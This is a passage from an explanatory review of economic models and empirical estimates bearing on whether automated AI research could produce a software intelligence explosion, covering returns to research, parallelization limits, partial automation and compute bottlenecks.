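In practice, though, the difference between very fast growth and infinite growth may matter little. In the example with r = 1.5 and λ = 1, suppose that a development cycle takes at least a month and can at most double A. This limit first slows progress at the twelfth doubling. By then, about four and a half years have passed and A is 2,000 times its starting value, and it can keep doubling every month until another limit slows it.

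*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* also finds that the length of the development cycle limits self-amplification once research is very productive, and that rising difficulty can later end it. Its model includes several organisations, and if they share their improvements, the research community can become self-amplifying even when no single organisation would be. An explosion across the industry might therefore not show up in an r estimated for one company alone.

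Ord also describes several ceilings on A that an explosion could reach long before any ultimate limit of intelligence. The best possible neural network might be far worse than the best possible algorithm of some other kind. Training data might also lack much of what people know but rarely put into words.

### Research that has to happen in order

When λ is below 1, each extra researcher speeds up progress by less than the last, but enough of them can still make research arbitrarily fast. At λ = 0.2, for example, doubling the speed of progress takes 32 times as many researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that it is implausible for research to speed up without limit in this way. He gives the example of trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could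 do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible changes, make them, test them and then probably repeat the process.

Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use at once. The ceiling depends on what he calls parallelization technology, which means the tools and methods for dividing research, coordinating it and combining the results. An accurate simulator of the factory, for example, would let engineers test many changes at the same time. Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents does something similar for software work. Useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology.

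The consequences for AI depend on how quickly the ceiling rises. If it keeps up with the growing number of AI researchers, the usual threshold for r still applies. If it rises more slowly but still faster than the technology itself, an explosion still occurs, but a slower one. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

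This makes historical estimates of r more useful for ruling out an explosion than for predicting one. If algorithms have improved more slowly than research effort has grown, there is no software explosion in Trammell's model either. If they have improved faster, an explosion may or may not follow. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than any difficulty in using them together. If he is right, past data would be of little help in predicting what happens when a workforce grows from thousands to millions.

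AI research can't all happen at once, for two reasons. Experiments contain calculations that have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments but don't make each one shorter. Researchers also have to learn from one another's results and avoid repeating one another's work. AI systems doing research may be much better at this than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment records immediately. For this reason, Trammell expects that automation could bring a large one-time rise in the ceiling on research speed. But identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell writes that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

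Trammell identifies a quantity that earlier models left out and that researchers have barely studied, but he does not claim that the ceiling will prevent an explosion, or even delay one. AI systems could also speed up research by getting better at choosing what to work on, which doesn't require more of them. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. Researchers could then see how many agents can work on a problem before extra ones mostly repeat work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. They would have to design the experiment carefully, since progress might also slow because the easy improvements had run out.

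## How fast do returns to AI research diminish?

Fully automated research speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1. The history of other technologies gives some reason to expect a low value. *Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing*, an opinion post from From the New World, argues that useful discoveries have become harder to make in every research field in history. The claim covers fields that invent their own tools, such as microscopes and particle accelerators, and fields that reinvest the money their products earn. It argues that there is no reason for AI to be an exception, and puts the chance of runaway self-improvement far below 0.01%.

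### Chips, crops and medicine

The best evidence for this objection comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). They measured research productivity as a technology's percentage growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers working on it, which is the number that research spending could have hired at the earnings of highly educated workers. If research productivity stayed constant, a team of fixed size could keep a technology growing at the same percentage rate forever.

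The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, a regularity known as Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues added up the relevant research spending of Intel, Fairchild, Motorola and more than 25 other firms, and found that keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years.

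Research productivity has also fallen in farming, by 4 to 6% a year, while yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat have risen by 1.5% a year since 1960, according to *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline*, NBER's summary of the study. Research aimed at reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease became less productive at a similar rate, though other medical measures gave more mixed results.

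Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity across the entire US economy has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, as research effort grew 23-fold and productivity growth slowed. New technologies have therefore not fully offset the diminishing returns to research on existing ones.

Chips look worse than crops in the annual figures because they improved far more each year. At these rates, each doubling of chip density needed only about 14% more researchers than the one before. Doubling crop yields takes about 46 years, and by then the same percentage growth needs roughly ten times as many researchers. The value of r is about 5 for chips and about 0.3 for crops. Chips have the mildest diminishing returns of all the fields in the study. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, commenting on an early draft that put the increase in researchers at 25-fold, described the result as unsurprising.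 Chips had become about 32 million times as dense by then, and the next doubling meant adding as much density as all the earlier ones combined.

Chips and crops both have diminishing returns to research, but only for chips do they diminish slowly enough that progress would accelerate if the technology did its own research. If doubling chip density also doubled the number of researchers, each doubling would supply 100% more researchers when the next one needed only 14% more. Crop research would soon slow down under the same assumption. The historical record therefore shows that AI research will get harder, but not that it will get harder fast enough to stop an explosion. The comparison with microscopes also has a weakness, because a microscope helps a biologist without replacing one.

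The chip figure for r is probably too high for a process in which only labour grows because, as Chan and colleagues point out, Bloom's measure of research spending includes equipment as well as people.

### Estimates for AI software

Researchers usually estimate r for software by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.33 doublings. Staff at the leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, or 1.24 doublings. Dividing 1.33 by 1.24 gives an r of 1.07.

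Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, mainly measured research input by the number of published papers. They also tried a measure that combines OpenAI's staff with the compute it buys. The table adds an estimate by Ege Erdil and co-authors (2024) and one by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025), both of which Tadepalli cites.

| Source | Data | Central r | Range |
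|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and co-authors | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision, papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning, papers | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | not given |
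| Forethought | Several fields, with judgement | not given | 1–4 |
| Forethought | The same, with hardware fixed | not given | 0.5–2 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running models, company staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one statistical interval excludes values below 1. That interval is for language models, the most relevant field, but the same researchers get 0.96 when they measure research input differently. Chess has the lowest estimate. It also has the best data on progress, because chess programs have ratings for each year, while the other fields have only an average trend.

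Forethought's range involves more judgement than the others. It starts from estimates of r that include 1.4 for computer vision, 0.8 for chess and 1.6 for reinforcement learning. Estimates for two older kinds of software are 3.5 for solving logic problems and 1.1 for linear programming. A rough calculation for algorithms in general gives 4, because the typical algorithm improved by 28% a year while the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%. Forethought then raised its estimate with two adjustments, neither based on direct measurement, because these figures leave out much of what makes AI better. Improvements made after the main training run multiply the gains from better training, which might double r, and entirely new abilities might double it again.

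### What counts as research input?

Papers and staff numbers are poor measures of research effort. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from other areas. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, uses connections inspired by work on computer vision. Counting only company staff leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly. Ho and Whitfill suggest that including it would lower the measured growth of research input and so raise the estimate of r. But academic research may matter less if its ideas often fail at the scale of the largest models.

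The choice of how to measure research input can change the answer. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, using staff growth at the leading companies gives an r of 1.07. Adding the growth of experimental compute lowers r to 0.80. But research and engineering staff across the whole sector has grown by only about 23% a year, according to figures Tadepalli cites, which would raise r to 4.4. Staff at the leading companies seems the better measure for predicting what those companies could do, but it leaves out the outside work they build on.

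Ho and Whitfill's calculations also produce an implausible value for one of the two exponents whose ratio is r. The value implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, but duplicated work should make the increase less than double. Ho and Whitfill hope that r is more reliable than the individual exponents. Even if it is, any forecast that uses the exponents separately to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate will still contain the error.

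A more serious problem is that the companies that hired more researchers also gave them many more chips for experiments, so some of the progress that these estimates credit to people may have come from the chips. A software intelligence explosion would have no extra chips. Ho and Whitfill estimate from spending that compute accounts for about two thirds of research input. OpenAI's 2024 budget included $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which puts compute's share at 59%. A more careful calculation gives about 75%.

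In a standard economic model, if labour supplies a third of research input and only labour grows, r falls to a third of its value. The estimate for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63, and the one for computer vision from 1.26 to 0.42. Only the very top of the interval for language models stays above 1.

Forethought cuts its own range only by half because it expects more efficient software to reduce the compute each experiment needs, and AI researchers to design better experiments and learn more from small ones. Both adjustments are guesses about research with fixed hardware, which has never been observed, since compute has grown throughout the period the data cover. But some adjustment is clearly necessary, and an unadjusted r slightly above 1 is weak evidence for an explosion with fixed hardware.

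### How much has software really improved?

Efficiency growth is even harder to measure than research input. Tadepalli combines four estimates, which differ by more than a factor of ten. One uses the prices of openly available models to measure how quickly the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science has fallen, after removing the effect of better hardware. This is the most relevant measure because running costs determine how many AI researchers a given set of chips can support, but it covers only a few models and less than two years. Two others measure the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance.

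Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give the lowest estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, where they tried to identify which inventions had reduced the compute needed to train language models. The last column of the table shows each growth rate divided by staff growth at the leading companies.

| Measure of efficiency | Improvement per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running a model at a fixed test score | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
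| Compute to train a language model | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Compute to train an image classifier | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| All training gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain | 2.1-fold | 0.86 |
| Only the gains that are the same at every scale | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

These values of r are rough because the two training measures and Gundlach's figures mostly cover the decade before 2023, while the staff numbers begin in late 2022. Tadepalli's 1.07 is a weighted average that gives running costs half the weight and leaves out the fourth row.

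### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without particular innovations, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Most of the innovations saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the individual gains would give a 21.7-fold improvement in compute efficiency over an older model, but the combined improvement was 7.9-fold.

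An earlier analysis of published models had found a 22,000-fold improvement in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold from their small experiments, even with generous estimates for innovations they didn't test. They found most of the missing progress by training models of different sizes, which showed that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew with compute. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The researchers estimated the gap at about 77-fold for the training budgets of 2017 and several hundredfold for those of 2023.

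The second important change, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, also mattered more in large training runs. In total, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a 3,360-fold improvement at 2023 budgets, or almost 12 doublings. The two changes that depend on scale account for more than ten of these doublings, and everything else accounts for fewer than one and a half.

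The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, so a company that adopted the transformer in 2017 could record years of further "algorithmic progress" just by buying more chips. That source of progress disappears in a software intelligence explosion, where compute is fixed. Estimates of r (the returns to research effort) based on the historical trend are therefore too high for that scenario, because they attribute to research some gains that came from larger budgets.

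Counting only the gains that are the same at every scale, as the last row of the table does, would be equally wrong, because it leaves out real progress such as the invention of the transformer. If AI researchers found a design today with as large an advantage at current budgets, they would get the whole benefit at once, without any new chips. An r of 0.10 excludes such discoveries, so it is best read as close to a lower limit.

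Finding an algorithmic improvement might be harder than using it. An improvement that helps mainly at large scale can look minor in a small experiment, or even seem to make the model worse. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) similarly reports that the algorithmic improvements with the largest benefits at scale take the most compute to find and confirm. If compute stays fixed, researchers could therefore gain less from known methods and be less likely to find new ones.

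Scale also makes the measured rate of progress depend on which older model is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that all use the same technique, mixture of experts, in which only part of the network handles each word. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the growth rate by that comparison is zero. A forecast of rapid progress over a 2012 model could therefore be correct even if current models gained nothing from better algorithms.

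Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from tiny models to budgets thousands of times larger, so a small error in the LSTM's trend would change the total considerably. They didn't test the effect of better training data, and their study stops in 2023, before companies began training models to reason at length. According to one estimate they cite, that training improved models as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, though the models also cost more to run.

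### Do past returns predict future ones?

Progress in AI software has been much less steady than progress in chip research, whose long, even record is the best reason to expect r to stay roughly constant. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the efficiency doublings they could explain to the transformer alone. Estimates of r will be high for a period that includes such an invention and could be very low for the years after it. An average over both periods is little help in predicting when the next such invention will arrive.

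Forethought gives another reason to expect lower returns with fixed hardware. Each increase in compute has let researchers try methods at a new scale, where they may have found easy improvements. If compute stopped growing, that source of improvements would end, and r might fall below its historical value just as AI took over the research.

Other omissions may make estimates of r too low. Most estimates ignore improvements made after the main training run, which have become a larger part of AI development. They also assume that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Chan and colleagues point out that if Tadepalli's criticism of that assumption is right, gains in researchers' ability could make the true r higher. Nobody knows how hard such gains will be to find.

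No estimate settles whether r is above 1 when compute is fixed. Historical estimates cluster slightly above 1, but correcting for compute seems likely to bring them below 1 unless AI researchers can learn much more from each experiment.

Ho and Whitfill argue that more statistical work on the existing data will add little, and propose experiments instead. One experiment would measure how much software progress comes from better data and how much from better algorithms, by changing one while holding the other fixed. They think an explosion would be less likely if most progress came from data, though AI systems might learn to produce better data themselves. Another would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they improve the same software. If teams with small budgets did nearly as well, fixed compute would be a weaker constraint than spending shares suggest.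 A third would test whether methods discovered in small training runs still work in large ones.

AI agents could make the second experiment much easier to run than it was in 2025, because a company can give identical copies of a system different budgets and repeat the test many times. The third remains expensive because confirming that a method works at the largest scale requires a training run of that size, which very few companies can afford. Those companies also hold much of the data that outside researchers lack. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring these companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, which would replace some of the guesses behind current estimates of r.

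## What if some research tasks cannot be automated?

The threshold at r = 1 applies once AI does all of the research. If people still have to do part of it, that part can limit overall progress, however good AI becomes at the rest. How much it limits progress depends on whether people can move to the tasks AI can't yet do, and on how quickly AI takes over those tasks.

### The arithmetic of partial automation

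Suppose a project has ten one-week steps that have to happen in order, and AI learns to do nine of them instantly while the tenth stays at human speed. The project now takes one week instead of ten, so research goes ten times faster, but making AI even faster can't help. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If a share h of the work stays at its old speed, the whole project can go at most 1/h times faster. The limit is a 5-fold speedup if people keep 20% of the work, and a 100-fold speedup if they keep 1%.

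This calculation assumes that the people who did the other nine steps now do nothing. Suppose ten specialists each handled one step. Once AI does nine steps, all ten can work on the last one. If the work divides perfectly among them, that step takes a tenth of a week, and the project goes 100 times faster. In practice the gain would be smaller, because specialists need retraining and ten people don't reach a decision ten times as fast as one.

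AI may also take over more of the work each year. If it automates half of the remaining human work annually, the human share falls from 10% to 5% and then 2.5%. The limit rises from 10 to 20 and then 40, or from 100 to 400 and then 1,600 if people can move freely to the remaining tasks. The remaining human work still limits progress every year, but less each time. So Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could happen even if some tasks resist automation, provided that AI keeps taking over work fast enough. They cite Davidson and colleagues, who found this possible in principle when AI automates research on both software and hardware. But Chan and colleagues add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, or how much those tasks would slow progress.

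### Why an explosion needs both capability and efficiency

In October 2026, Tadepalli built a model of AI research around this problem. In the model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the research output AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Compute includes only the chips that run AI researchers, not the compute needed for experiments, which could be a separate bottleneck.

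The tasks are complements, so a huge amount of one can't make up for a shortage of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one task can replace another. At σ = 0, research needs every task in fixed proportions. The ten-step project with people reassigned corresponds to σ = 0.5. Nobody has measured σ for AI research, so Tadepalli's main estimate uses 0.61, a value from a model of automation across the economy.

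Two ceilings limit research capacity, the amount of research that people and AI can do together:

research capacity ≤ L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

research capacity ≤ L + X

L is the number of human researchers, α (alpha) is capability, and X is the amount of AI labour, counted in human researchers. The first ceiling is the most that L people could support if AI labour were unlimited. When AI can do 90% of tasks, this ceiling is 10 times L at σ = 0, 100 times L at σ = 0.5 and about 370 times L at σ = 0.61. The second ceiling is all the labour available.

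The table applies Tadepalli's formula to a company with 100 human researchers, at σ = 0.5. Each entry is the company's research capacity, counted in human researchers.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour worth 900 researchers | AI labour worth 9,000 | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 360 | 396 | 400 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 5,300 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 9,100 | 1,000,000 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, ten times as much AI labour raises research capacity by just 10%, because the people doing the other half can't keep up. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which the tasks that improve slowly come to limit the overall pace. Greater capability isn't enough by itself either. If AI labour is worth 900 researchers, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% adds nothing, because the same 900 have to cover more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency improvements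 to population growth for AI researchers, because without them the number of AI researchers stays fixed while the research gets harder.

Both ceilings therefore have to rise faster than the difficulty of research. Tadepalli expresses this with two returns:

efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

As in Charles Jones's equation, λ represents duplicated work and β represents rising difficulty. A 1% improvement in technology raises efficiency by η% (eta) and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ% (mu). Efficiency returns are the number of times AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. This is r again, measured by the cost of running models. Capability returns are the number of times the first ceiling doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A software intelligence explosion happens only if both returns are above 1, and the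 lower one determines how strongly progress eventually accelerates.

In this model, some tasks always stay with people, but an explosion is still possible if the human share shrinks fast enough. Because the model always leaves some tasks to people, it is unsuitable for a company that has automated everything.

### Turning time horizons into an automated share

Capability is hard to measure because no public list shows which AI research tasks AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it has published only totals. Tadepalli instead starts from AI's time horizon, which is the length of task that AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If AI can do every task up to a certain length, its capability is the share of all research hours spent on tasks of that length or shorter.

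To estimate how research hours are spread across tasks of different lengths, Tadepalli used software and research tasks that METR had paid skilled people to complete. Among the longer tasks, the working hours in tasks above a given length fall by about 60% each time that length doubles. Each doubling of the time horizon would therefore automate about 60% of the remaining human work. If people still did half the work, their share would fall to 20% after one doubling, 8% after two and 3% after three.

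Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to extra training compute, which wouldn't be available in a software explosion. This gives an estimate of 3.45 for capability returns, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. At 3.45, each doubling of research effort raises the first ceiling about 11-fold, when twofold would be enough. Efficiency returns are only 1.07.

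Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each uncertain input at random from a range of plausible values.

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

The 49% is the share of simulations that produce an explosion when inputs are drawn from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion, since different ranges would give a different share. The more robust finding is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because its returns are the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. Knowing exactly how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing the other five inputs exactly would together remove 24%. An explosion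 occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

These percentages describe uncertainty about the inputs, assuming the model is right, so they don't account for the possibility that time horizons are a poor guide to how much research AI can do.

### Does task length measure difficulty?

The calculation assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. But longer tasks aren't always harder. A researcher might need several weeks to translate a large program into another language, though the work is mostly routine, and only ten minutes to decide whether a strange result is a bug or a discovery. If AI struggles with judgments like that, people will still have to make them even as its time horizon grows.

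METR's tasks have little of the messiness of real work. They are scored automatically, have a clear scope and require little outside context. METR rates each task on 16 features that make real work messy, and the average task scores 3.2 out of 16, with none above 8. AI could therefore master very long tasks with clear goals while people continued to do the messy ones.

There is also little data on long tasks. Tadepalli estimated the 60% figure from 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, while research projects can last months. If the estimate includes every task longer than one hour, each doubling of the time horizon automates only about 30% of the remaining work. Capability returns then fall to about 1.4, or to about 0.5 if research also needs its tasks in fixed proportions. The central estimate falls below 1 only when both pessimistic assumptions are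 combined.

A more basic problem would arise if AI could never do some of the work. This could rule out a self-sustaining explosion but still allow a large one-off jump. If people had to do 2% of the work forever, the capability condition for a self-sustaining explosion would eventually fail, but at σ = 0.5, research capacity could still grow up to 2,500-fold before the human work limited it. Even if researchers duplicated so much work that λ was only 0.2, the low value that Forethought's cautious guess implies, progress would go about five times faster.

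The model may also understate what AI could do. If AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would count this only as an efficiency gain on that one task. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement, which some other forecasts emphasise.

### Benjamin Jones on the limits of brilliant machines

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) is more sceptical in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. His model, which covers research in any field, calculates the speed-up from the share of tasks that machines do, how good machines are at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. He usually sets the strength of bottlenecks to the equivalent of σ = 0.5, as in Amdahl's law. He also co-wrote an earlier study of teamwork in hundreds of scientific and technological fields, which found about this value for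 the typical field, although it measured differences between people rather than machines.

About a third of research spending already goes on things other than labour. Jones calculates that if every research machine became infinitely good at what it does now, progress would be only 2.25 times faster. The figure falls to 1.44 if AI could perform only half of those machine tasks and the rest needed equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators. Economics offers some historical evidence for such limits. A computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

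Taking over more human tasks makes a much bigger difference. These are the limits with infinitely good machines:

| Share of current human tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

The last figure combines two gains. Moving everyone to the remaining tenth of the tasks gives a factor of 100, as in the ten-step project, and the machine tasks that no longer take time or money give a further factor of 2.25. For a tenfold speed-up, AI has to take over slightly more than half of human tasks, however intelligent it is. Beyond that point, the more tasks AI takes over, the less productive it has to be at each. At 60% of tasks, the machines have to be about 100 times as productive as today's, and at 80% only about ten times. Jones concludes that millions of AI geniuses would not transform a field if they could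 do only a minority of its research.

This is a strong argument against expecting too much from AI that excels at a few tasks, but a weaker one against an explosion in AI research, because Jones takes the abilities of machines as given and calculates the immediate effect of a single improvement. In AI research, faster progress also produces better machines, which can then take over more tasks. Jones makes an exception for fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design. He says superintelligent AI could multiply progress enormously in those fields. AI research is close to software design, but it also depends on experiments.

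Jones and Tadepalli use nearly the same mathematics, so they differ mostly on how many tasks AI will take over and how soon. Jones suggests a way to measure this without relying on task length. Researchers would divide a field's work into small tasks, compare what people and AI cost on each, and then vary the effort put into particular tasks to see how much the weakest ones limit the overall result. A test called PaperBench already divides up one kind of work, splitting the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded pieces. But replication doesn't include choosing what to study, which may be the last thing AI takes over.

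### Nathan Lambert on friction

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects those last tasks to be decisive. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March 2026, he accepts that AI is becoming central to AI development and that rapid progress will follow for a year or more. But he thinks friction will grow as companies add agents and compute, so progress will look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect.

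His first reason is that AI automates research too narrowly. An agent can raise one score, such as a model's accuracy at predicting text, but the best researchers make many improvements work together without making anything else worse. When Lambert was a doctoral student, people were very excited about programs that searched for better network designs and settings, the same kind of automation that impressed Drexler in 2018, but these programs never changed Lambert's job.

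Lambert's second reason is that extra agents soon stop helping. One researcher can benefit greatly from three or four agents, and a few people can make good use of 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. Similar agents also tend to propose similar solutions. Finally, people will keep arguing over which projects get the compute, although Lambert considers this a minor obstacle.

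It is unclear how long the limit on the number of useful agents will last. One reader of Interconnects asked whether the friction was permanent or just the current bottleneck. Another wondered whether much research could be turned into tasks that are easy to check, which large numbers of agents could do with little friction. Six months after the essay, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Where I stand on RSI* that a few organisations, particularly OpenAI and Anthropic, were using thousands of agents at once, and that such agents worked "fairly productively". But the leading companies employ thousands of researchers, so this could average only a few agents per researcher, well within the limit he described.

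Some evidence points against nearly linear progress. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores were improving about twice as fast as in earlier years, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to help from AI (reported in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). However, benchmarks are well-defined targets, which Lambert expects AI to be good at. The doubling could also be a one-off speed-up, which is compatible with growing friction. METR notes that Lambert uses "recursive self-improvement" only in its strict, faster-than-exponential sense, so he can reject the term and still expect AI to speed up research considerably.

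Lambert's argument has the same gap as Good's, though it reaches the opposite conclusion. Friction reduces the gain from each round of improvement, but progress slows only if the gain becomes too small to make up for the work the next round requires, and Lambert doesn't estimate either quantity. "Linear" also has no fixed meaning until he chooses a scale, as Ord's example of chess ratings showed.

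Lambert's most serious worry is that AI will refine existing methods without inventing new ones. One invention, the transformer, accounts for most of the efficiency doublings that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. If people still have to come up with ideas like that, their work could have a very large effect on progress even if it makes up a small share of the hours spent on AI research. AI might still help by testing people's ideas much faster, so that good ones don't go untried for years. Inventions on that scale are so rare that several years without one from an AI system would not show that AI can't make them.

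## Could computing power, data or training time hold back the software loop?

Even if AI systems could do all the thinking in AI research, they would still need chips to find out which ideas work. Researchers usually test an idea by training one model with it and one without, then comparing the two. They start with small models because large ones are expensive, but a result from a small model may not hold at full scale. The transformer's advantage, for example, grew as models got larger.

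A software intelligence explosion would take place with a fixed stock of chips, so a huge AI workforce might have far more ideas than it could test. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to the idea. Data and training time could also limit progress.

### Three uses for the same chips

A company that automates its research must divide its compute among running experiments, training its main models, running the AI researchers and serving customers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, but the estimate assumes these would get all the compute the company has for running models, leaving none for customers.

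Experiments and other preparatory work cost much more than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data (training material that AI generates) and unreleased models. Final runs took 12.3% of this spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the computation is probably lower than their share of the cost.

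These figures suggest that labour makes up even less of research input than the one third estimated earlier. If all compute except the final training runs counts as research compute, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on it in 2024, against $700 million on salaries. Compute would then account for 87% of research spending.

Outsiders know little about how companies would divide their chips once AI did the research. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* found no public data on how much compute any company uses to run AI systems that do research. The 49% of Tadepalli's simulations that end in an explosion assume that a shortage of chips for experiments never slows the research.

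### A hundred times the researchers with the same chips

Suppose 1,000 researchers share 100,000 chips for experiments, or 100 chips each. AI then raises research labour to the equivalent of 100,000 people, with one chip each. How much more research they do depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between labour and compute.

If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and careful thought can replace many experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and beyond some point extra researchers add almost nothing. The table uses the standard economic formula and assumes that compute initially supplies two thirds of research input.

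| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Research effort with 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 20 times | 1,700 times |
| 1 | 4.6 times | 22 times |
| 0.5 | 1.49 times | 1.50 times |
| 0 | unchanged | unchanged |

At σ = 0.5, research effort can rise by at most half, however many researchers there are. The ceiling would be higher if researchers were the scarcer input at the start. For example, if compute supplied only a tenth of research input, effort could rise up to tenfold.

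The condition for an explosion also depends on σ. When σ is above 1, progress accelerates if r is above 1, the usual threshold. When σ is exactly 1, r must first be multiplied by labour's share of research input, the correction that cut the estimates of r to a third. When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so progress keeps accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one easier to find. If discoveries did work that way, a fixed team of people could have caused an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu (2025) consider this fairly implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

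### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI companies changed their mix of staff and compute as prices changed. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, with 27 yearly observations in total. They took staff numbers from a business database and the price of compute from chip rental rates. Wages came from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites.

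In the first version of the model, research combines labour with compute, and the estimated σ is 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. In the second version, research combines labour with "near-frontier" experiments, whose size grows with the company's main training runs, and the estimated σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

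The two versions give different results because the first uses the price of a unit of compute and the second uses the price of an experiment at the scale of the largest training runs. Over the period, staff spending fell as a share of research budgets, and the price of a unit of compute fell sharply relative to wages. In the first version, companies shifted their budgets towards compute as it got cheaper, as they would if it could replace researchers. But training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. If the price of compute halves while the largest run grows tenfold, an experiment at that scale costs five times as much. In the second version, companies therefore spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments that were getting more expensive, as they would if researchers could not replace them.

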